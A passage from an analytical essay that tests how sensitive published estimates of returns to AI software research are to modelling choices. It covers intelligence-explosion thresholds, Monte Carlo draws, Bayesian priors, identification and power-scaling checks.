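Outside knowledge rules out the last row, since nobody thinks doubling a laboratory's staff makes progress 16 times as fast. It also counts against the middle row, because the 17-month figure depends on a λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic.

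A second calculation by Chan and colleagues shows the problem with λ = 1.40. They estimate that one leading company has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, compared with the few thousand it employs. If the research workforce grew a thousandfold, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast with λ = 1.40, compared with 16 times as fast with λ = 0.4. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump because it starts from today's pace.

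A low λ also makes the limits of software more important. With λ = 0.4, progress becomes ten times as fast only after efficiency has risen by nearly nine powers of ten. Forethought's range for how far efficiency can rise before reaching its limits starts at six powers of ten, so software might reach them first.

Few modellers assume acceleration as fast as in the middle row. In Forethought's simulation, fewer than 1% of draws would start with each doubling taking only 76% as long as the one before, although Forethought measures software differently. With the exponents in *GATE*, the same equation gives 95%, and progress would take over six years to become ten times as fast. *GATE*'s r of 1.25 is only slightly below the 1.39 of Chan and colleagues, so most of this difference comes from λ.

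### An explosion in 49% of draws

Tadepalli avoids the problem of choosing λ by asking only whether progress accelerates, which depends on ratios that the data can determine.

The model has two thresholds because AI can contribute to research in two ways. It can do tasks more cheaply, which is efficiency, or do a larger share of the tasks, which is capability. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. If capability alone improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both returns to exceed 1:

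efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

| Input | Central value | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four published estimates, with chosen weights |
| g_R, growth of research input | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers; the top of the range also counts compute, and the bottom mirrors the top |
| g_h, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI |
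| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A published estimate |
| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | A curve fitted to timed tasks |
| σ, how easily some research tasks replace others | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | An assumption from *GATE* |

Growth rates are in natural logarithms per year. The inputs based on measurements also depend on choices. The central value of k, for example, comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. No direct estimate of σ exists, so Tadepalli borrows the value assumed in *GATE*.

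The weights used to combine four estimates of efficiency growth into g_ν matter most. The estimates are 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to 1.17 because it measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. But that estimate comes from a few models over a short period, so the other three get a sixth each. The lowest, 0.09, counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of compute.

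| Weights | Efficiency returns | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.07 | 56% |
| Equal weights | 0.92 | 42% |
| Lowest estimate left out, others in proportion | 1.26 | 69% |

The last two rows use the published pooling method with different weights and a normal approximation. Both sets of weights are defensible, but one puts the central estimate above 1 and the other puts it below.

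The ranges can also shift the central result. Capability returns are 3.45 when every input is at its central value, but the median in the simulation is 2.01. The ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them, so a typical draw is less favourable to an explosion than the central case.

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from distributions chosen to span the published evidence. With so many draws, the random error in the 49% is only about a tenth of a percentage point. More draws would not reduce the much larger uncertainty about the weights and ranges.

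Tadepalli also compares the efficiency returns with published estimates of r, whose central values lie between about 0.8 and 4. The two agree, but their sources overlap, which weakens the support this agreement provides. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 started from the vision data, Ho and Whitfill's vision estimate also uses them, and one of the four efficiency rates in the new calculation comes from the same data.

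### Solving for a threshold

Nobody knows how much a given gain in AI capability raises the output of AI research, so the calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead solves for how large that effect would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself.

It measures capability with Epoch AI's index, which rises about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. If one extra point makes research x% more productive, and returns to research are 1, efficiency eventually rises by about x%, which adds 6.5 × x/100 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if this is more than the original point, so x must exceed 100/6.5, or about 15%. Based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, a rough estimate of x is 9%, though it is rising.

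The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold depends on the returns of 1, which are partly an assumption. The threefold yearly growth in efficiency is a published estimate. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses estimates for staff and chips to arrive at threefold growth in research input as well.

| Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
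|---|---|
| 1, as assumed | 15% |
| 1.25, as in *GATE* | 12% |
| 1.71 | 9% |
| 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models | 8% |
| 2.10, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 7% |

If the returns are above about 1.7, a gain of 9% per point is already enough. The calibration's list of published estimates includes the tenfold growth rate that would put the returns above that level. The 1.89 is less comparable because its measure of research input comes from publication records and leaves out compute. Research input may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work grew 100-fold in six months.

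### Simulated draws and posteriors

In a Monte Carlo simulation like Forethought's or Tadepalli's, the modeller chooses a distribution for each input, draws from it many times and counts the results. Past data may have helped to set the distributions, but no step checks whether a particular combination of inputs would have produced the history we observe. A Bayesian posterior can look similar, since it also gives a spread of possible values and the percentage of them above 1, but it gives less weight to combinations that fit that history badly.

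In the vision estimates, the posterior intervals for λ and β each span about a factor of twenty. Drawing the two exponents independently from distributions that wide would give r a 90% range of about 0.17 to 12. The posterior range is only 0.82 to 2.42, because the data and the prior on the starting rate together rule out most pairs with a high λ and a low β, or the reverse.

Forethought avoids this problem by drawing r and p separately instead of λ and β, but the chance that r exceeds 1 still follows from the chosen range. A median of 1.2 with a range extending a factor of three on each side gives a 58% chance. With the same evidence, a factor of 1.5 would give 72%, and a factor of ten would give 54%.

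Forethought relies on judgment because its model needs values for the limits of software and for research by large numbers of AI systems, and no one has observed either. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, has little confidence in the specific numbers, and lets readers enter their own. Tadepalli also relies on judgment, considering the data too noisy, and too much a product of human-led research, to support a precise probability. The simulation can still show which measurement would be most useful.

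A modeller who declines to make a judgment still builds an assumption into the model. If Forethought had ignored improvements made after initial training, it would in effect have set the factor for them to 1, and its central estimate of r would have been 0.83. Chan and colleagues discuss the same omission but make no numerical correction for it. Readers can see and dispute a stated factor of 1.45 more easily than an unstated factor of 1.

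## How much of each answer comes from the data

Statistical measures of how strongly a prior affects a posterior can be misleading for the software estimates, because the priors there determine how a growth rate translates into r as well as supplying a starting guess for r. Except where a source is named, the calculations below are illustrations based on the published estimates.

### Comparing the prior with the posterior

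The simplest test is how much narrower the posterior is than the prior. The table shows the width of each 90% interval for the four sparse fields, measured as the upper end divided by the lower end.

| | r | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1,400 | 160 | 160 |
| Computer vision | 2.9 | 21 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 25 | 18 |
| SAT solvers | 5.4 | 29 | 21 |
| Linear programming | 12.6 | 26 | 20 |

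For computer vision, the ratio for r falls by a factor of nearly 500, while the ratio for λ falls only by a factor of about eight. These drops alone don't show how much information the vision data contain about each parameter, because an interval can also shrink when the prior links one parameter to another.

Suppose an analyst learned only that r for vision is exactly 1.45. λ would have to equal 1.45β, and both exponents would have to be plausible under their half-Cauchy priors. These conditions alone give 90% intervals of 0.19–3.7 for β and 0.27–5.3 for λ. The published intervals, 0.22–4.05 and 0.29–6.02, are nearly the same. So λ narrows mostly because the prior on β rules out extreme values, and the data provide very little information about how progress responds to more researchers.

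As the sparse fields showed, how much the estimate of r narrows depends on the prior for the starting rate, θ_s. If that prior were flat in ln θ_s over a very wide range, with β fixed at 1 and no noise, observing the growth rate would leave the posterior for r the same as its prior. The data determine roughly where the published interval lies, but its width comes largely from the prior on θ_s.

Comparing interval widths can also understate how much the data matter. With a prior centred on the economy-wide r of 0.32 and a transfer spread ω of 0.25, the vision data raise the median from 0.32 to 0.55 but reduce the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end only from 2.3 to 1.9. The interval narrows little because the prior is already narrow.

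### What one growth rate can update

*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) studies models in which the data cannot determine all the parameters. A Bayesian analysis of such a model is always possible if the analyst gives every parameter a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1. But the data provide no information about some quantities, so their posteriors are identical to their priors.

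Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, shows how to find the part of the prior that the data can't update. The first step is to rewrite the parameters so that the probability of the data depends on only some of them. The data update the values of those parameters directly, but no data can change the distribution of the rest given those values.

With one growth rate, no noise and three unknowns (β, λ and θ_s), the Jones law predicts a total log gain in efficiency of

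G = (1/β) ln(1 + θ_s (exp(λ g_I T) − 1))

The unknowns β, λ and θ_s affect the prediction only through G, so we can describe the model by G, r and θ_s instead. The observed growth updates the analyst's beliefs about G, but for a given G, their beliefs about r and θ_s remain what the prior implied.

Learning G still changes the distribution of r indirectly, because different values of G go with different values of r under the prior. But measuring the same total gain better has a limited benefit. The likelihood for computer vision already treats the gain as exact, so testing thousands more image classifiers from 2012 and 2022 could move the interval for r but wouldn't systematically narrow it, whereas a measurement from around 2017 might.

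*Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) examines whether the posterior is still useful in such cases. Non-Bayesian methods report the identification region, the set of all values that would remain possible even if we knew the data's distribution exactly. With only one growth rate, the region for r is every positive number, so reporting it would be useless. A Bayesian posterior also indicates which values in the region are more plausible.

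In one of Gustafson's examples, some participants in a medical trial don't take the treatment assigned to them, so even infinite data leave a range of possible treatment effects. The best weighting based only on that range typically gave the true effect about 15% more probability density than cutting the prior off at the range's ends. But Gustafson computed this average by drawing the true effects from the analyst's prior. The corresponding gain for r depends on whether the half-Cauchy prior resembles how software fields really start. Chess is the only field here with data good enough to check this.

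Some parameters are identified in principle, but only weakly. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) lists sparse data and collinearity (explanatory variables moving together) as typical causes. The American productivity series has a collinearity problem.

Failure to converge and very wide posteriors are also signs that parameters may not be identified, according to *The Bayesian Way* (2025). Erdil and colleagues report that, with little data, a standard sampling algorithm could perform poorly and a slower one could work better. A slower algorithm can explore a badly determined posterior more reliably, but it adds no information about the parameters.

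### The prior's share of the precision

When the prior and the likelihood are both roughly normal, their precisions add. With a prior of standard deviation ω and a measurement of standard error s, the prior's share of the total is

(1/ω²) / (1/ω² + 1/s²)

For vision, with s = 0.33, the posterior mean gives the prior's centre a weight of about 63% at ω = 0.25 and 10% at ω = 1.

We can also express the same information as a number of observations. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, ask how many observations would turn a very vague prior into the one the analyst used. They match the two distributions by the curvature of their log densities. For a data set of 10 observations, they consider a prior worth one observation reasonable, but a prior worth 20 would dominate the result.

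In the normal case, the economy-wide prior has an effective sample size of s²/ω², which means it carries as much information as s²/ω² growth rates, each as informative as the one for vision. The last two columns of the table include the uncertainty in the vision doubling time, which raises s to about 0.60.

| ω | Prior's share, s = 0.33 | Effective sample size, s = 0.33 | Prior's share, s = 0.60 | Effective sample size, s = 0.60 |
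|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63% | 1.7 | 85% | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.43 | 59% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.11 | 26% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.03 | 8% | 0.09 |

The likelihood contains only one growth rate, so a prior with ω = 0.25 has more weight than all the AI data. Morita and colleagues find a one-to-ten ratio of prior to data reasonable, which would require an ω of about 1.0, or 1.9 with the larger error.

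A prior with a small share can still change the conclusion, because its effect also depends on how far its centre is from the data. The economy-wide value is so far below the vision estimate that the median of r falls below 1 once the prior's share exceeds 24%, even if the data supply three-quarters of the information. This threshold is the same for both values of s.

The share can also count information from a prior as if it came from the data. In computer vision, the prior on λ accounts for 36% of the precision of λ by this measure, but most of the other 64% apparently comes from the prior on β, as the check with r fixed at 1.45 showed. Similarly, the standard error of 0.33 for r in the table above depends on the prior for θ_s.

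A single effective sample size can be just as misleading for a model with several parameters. Morita and colleagues describe a trial of two cancer drugs in which the prior was worth 1.5 patients overall, but 547 and 757 patients for the separate effects of the two drugs and 0.01 for their interaction. They considered this appropriate because doctors had long experience with each drug alone. An analyst who reports one number for a model of research returns could hide a strong prior on the starting rate.

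How much of an answer is attributed to the data can also depend on how that share is measured. According to *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review of how drug trials use earlier data, two common definitions of effective sample size differ considerably for heavy-tailed priors. The half-Cauchy is very heavy-tailed, so an analyst reporting an effective sample size for the original software priors would need to state which definition they used.

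*Incorporating historical control information in ANCOVA models using the meta‐analytic‐predictive approach* measures how much pooled studies contribute to predicting a new one by comparing the prediction's variance with the variance it would have if the studies did not differ. In the five-field model, differences between fields raise the variance about twelvefold, so the five fields count as only about 0.4 of a field when predicting r for a new field. If the fields did not differ (τ = 0), they would count as all five.

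### Strengthening and weakening the prior

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of how much the posterior moves when the strength of the prior or the likelihood changes. The analyst raises one of the two to a power α and recomputes the posterior. Setting α = 2 doubles the log density, which halves the variance of a normal prior, while α = 0.5 doubles that variance. For the likelihood, α = 2 is roughly equivalent to having twice as many independent observations.

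The pattern of changes helps to diagnose the cause:

- If only the likelihood matters, the data dominate.
- If both matter, the prior and the data may disagree.
- If the prior matters much more than the likelihood, the data are weak.

Kallioinen and colleagues measure the change as a distance between distributions and suggest investigating when it reaches 0.05. A normal distribution reaches that threshold when doubling or halving the strength moves its mean by about 0.3 standard deviations.

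The table applies the idea to the vision estimate, using the economy-wide prior and s = 0.33. The last column averages the shifts from doubling and halving.

| ω | Median r | Prior twice as strong | Prior half as strong | Average shift, in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.1 |

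The prior with ω = 1 is close to the suggested threshold, even though it supplies only 10% of the precision. With ω = 0.5, halving the prior's strength moves the median above 1. Doubling the likelihood's strength gives the same medians as halving the prior's, so for the narrower priors both changes matter, and the test indicates a conflict between prior and data.

Such a conflict isn't necessarily a mistake. In a regression to predict body fat, Kallioinen and colleagues gave every coefficient the same prior, which was much too narrow for wrist circumference. Correcting it moved that coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. They changed the prior because they hadn't meant it to be so strong, and they caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. If an analyst chose ω = 0.25 because they believe, after careful thought, that AI research resembles other research, the conflict is a reason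 to re-examine both that belief and the vision data.

Power-scaling can miss important assumptions because it can't move a distribution without also changing its shape. Changing the time scale in the sparse-field model moves the prior but keeps its shape, so an analyst who finds little sensitivity to power-scaling could still get a different answer with another time scale.

The test is also limited in hierarchical models because strengthening the likelihood imitates having more data within each field, not having more fields. Doubling the precision of all five software estimates raises the estimate of τ from 0.43 to 0.51, and halving the precision lowers it to 0.16. Neither result shows what would happen if a sixth field were very different from the first five. Leaving out whole fields tests this more directly. When we left out chess, the prediction for it from the other four fields was overconfident.

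### Priors that give way to conflicting data

An analyst can use a robust mixture prior, which combines an informative component with a vague one, instead of choosing a single ω. The data update the probability of each component. If the observed growth is very unlikely under the informative component, most of the probability moves to the vague one and the outside evidence loses influence. Medical researchers use such mixtures to borrow data from earlier trials without relying on those data when the new patients look different.

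For vision, suppose the analyst gives 90% of the weight to an informative version of the economy-wide prior, with ω = 0.25, and 10% to a vague version, with ω = 2. Before the analyst sees the vision data, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 3%. The vision estimate is about 116 times as probable under the vague version, so the weight on the informative version falls from 90% to 7%. The median of r becomes 1.34, and the chance that r exceeds 1 rises to 78%.

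The data dominate that result only because it treats the standard error of 0.33 as correct. When the error in the doubling time is included, the estimate is only about 3.5 times as probable under the vague component as under the informative one. The informative component then keeps 72% of the weight, the median of r is about 0.45, and the chance that r exceeds 1 is 18%. The mixture responds strongly to conflict between the data and the informative prior, so understating the error in the AI data can make it discard the outside evidence too easily.

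The width of the vague component also has to be chosen carefully. Widening it from ω = 2 to ω = 10 spreads its probability over many absurd values of r, which makes the actual observation less likely under it. With s = 0.33, the weight on the informative component then falls only to 23% instead of 7%. In *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*, a study of methods for drug trials, the vague component contains as much information as one earlier patient, which is very little in a trial with many patients. The equivalent for vision would contain as much information as one growth rate. Its standard deviation would be 0.33, making it as informative as the entire data set.

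A mixture prior also reduces the influence of the outside evidence whenever it conflicts with the new data, whatever the cause. This makes sense in a clinical trial if the new measurements are reliable and the main question is whether the earlier patients are comparable. With AI software, the conflict could equally come from a poor efficiency estimate or from measuring research input by counting authors when compute drove much of the progress. A mixture prior can't distinguish these causes unless the analyst includes them in the likelihood.

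### The cases compared

Many of the assumptions that matter are choices about measurement, so testing only the prior would miss them. For each main estimate, the table shows how far r moves when one influential assumption changes, using the alternatives already considered. The ranges are not confidence intervals, and some alternatives are more extreme than others.

| Estimate | AI observations used | Assumption that moves r most | Resulting r | Crosses 1? |
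|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | One growth rate | Doubling time of 16 or 9 months | 0.82–1.45 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | One growth rate | Start at nine times the long-run rate, or on it | 0.63–1.66 | Yes |
| SAT solvers | None | Doubling time of two years, which nobody measured | Above 1 unless doubling takes over 8.3 years | Probably not |
| Linear programming | None | Start at three times the long-run rate, or a third of it | 0.89–2.21 | Yes |
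| Chess | None | Whether progress really slowed, or was steady | 0.83–2.4 | Yes |
| United States economy | None | λ of 0.5 or 1 | 0.25–0.29 | No |
| Average of the software fields | Two growth rates | Leaving out SAT solvers or chess | 0.97–1.73 | Yes, barely |
| Vision with an economy-wide prior | One growth rate | ω from 0.25 to 2 | 0.55–1.38 | Yes |
| Language models, with OpenAI's inputs | One growth rate each for efficiency, staff and compute | Efficiency growth of 2.5-fold or 16-fold a year | 0.81–2.41 | Yes |
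| Forethought's forecast | One growth rate | Whether efficient training also makes AI more capable | 0.60–1.2 | Yes |
| Tadepalli's efficiency returns | Four growth rates for efficiency, one for staff | Weights on the four efficiency estimates | 0.92–1.26 | Yes |

In every case that uses AI data, a defensible change of assumption can move r across 1. The two estimates that stay on one side use no AI data. However, estimates that start close to 1 cross it more easily. A small change is enough to move Tadepalli's value of 1.07 across, while the economy-wide prior has to move the vision estimate by about a third.

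One defense of the Bayesian method is that any estimate of r from a single growth rate requires assumptions. Even the naive ratio fixes θ_s at exactly 1, which is a stronger assumption than any prior discussed here and harder to notice. A reader who disagrees with a stated prior on θ_s can replace it and recalculate.

An analyst who finds steady growth plausible but not certain can use a prior that gives some probability to steady growth holding exactly and the rest to a model without that assumption. Gustafson proposes this kind of prior for simplifying assumptions in general. His example is a survey of HIV prevalence in which 36 of 787 test results are missing. If the missing results are like the others, the survey determines prevalence. If not, prevalence could lie anywhere within a range. Averaged over his simulated cases, this kind of prior reduced typical errors by 16% when the assumption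 was sometimes true and increased them by 12% when it was always false.

The method can seem to test an assumption that the data can't test. In the HIV survey, the weight on the missing results being like the others rose from 50% to 79%, although nobody had seen those results. It rose because few results were missing, which was more probable under the version of the prior that made this assumption. An analyst who gave half the weight to θ_s = 1 could get a similar update from one growth rate, but it wouldn't be evidence that growth was steady.

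Stating a prior makes it easier to criticise only if readers can see how it affects the results. Erdil and colleagues publish the full formula for their prior on θ_s, but they give results for only one time scale. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) describes a clearer way to set up the prior when the data identify only some quantities. The analyst first sets a prior on the quantities the data can determine, then a prior on the target given those quantities. For vision, the analyst would state directly which values of r are plausible for a field whose efficiency grew 10,000-fold while its number of authors grew 89% a year. Readers could then dispute that judgment without first working out what a half-Cauchy distribution on the starting rate implies about r.
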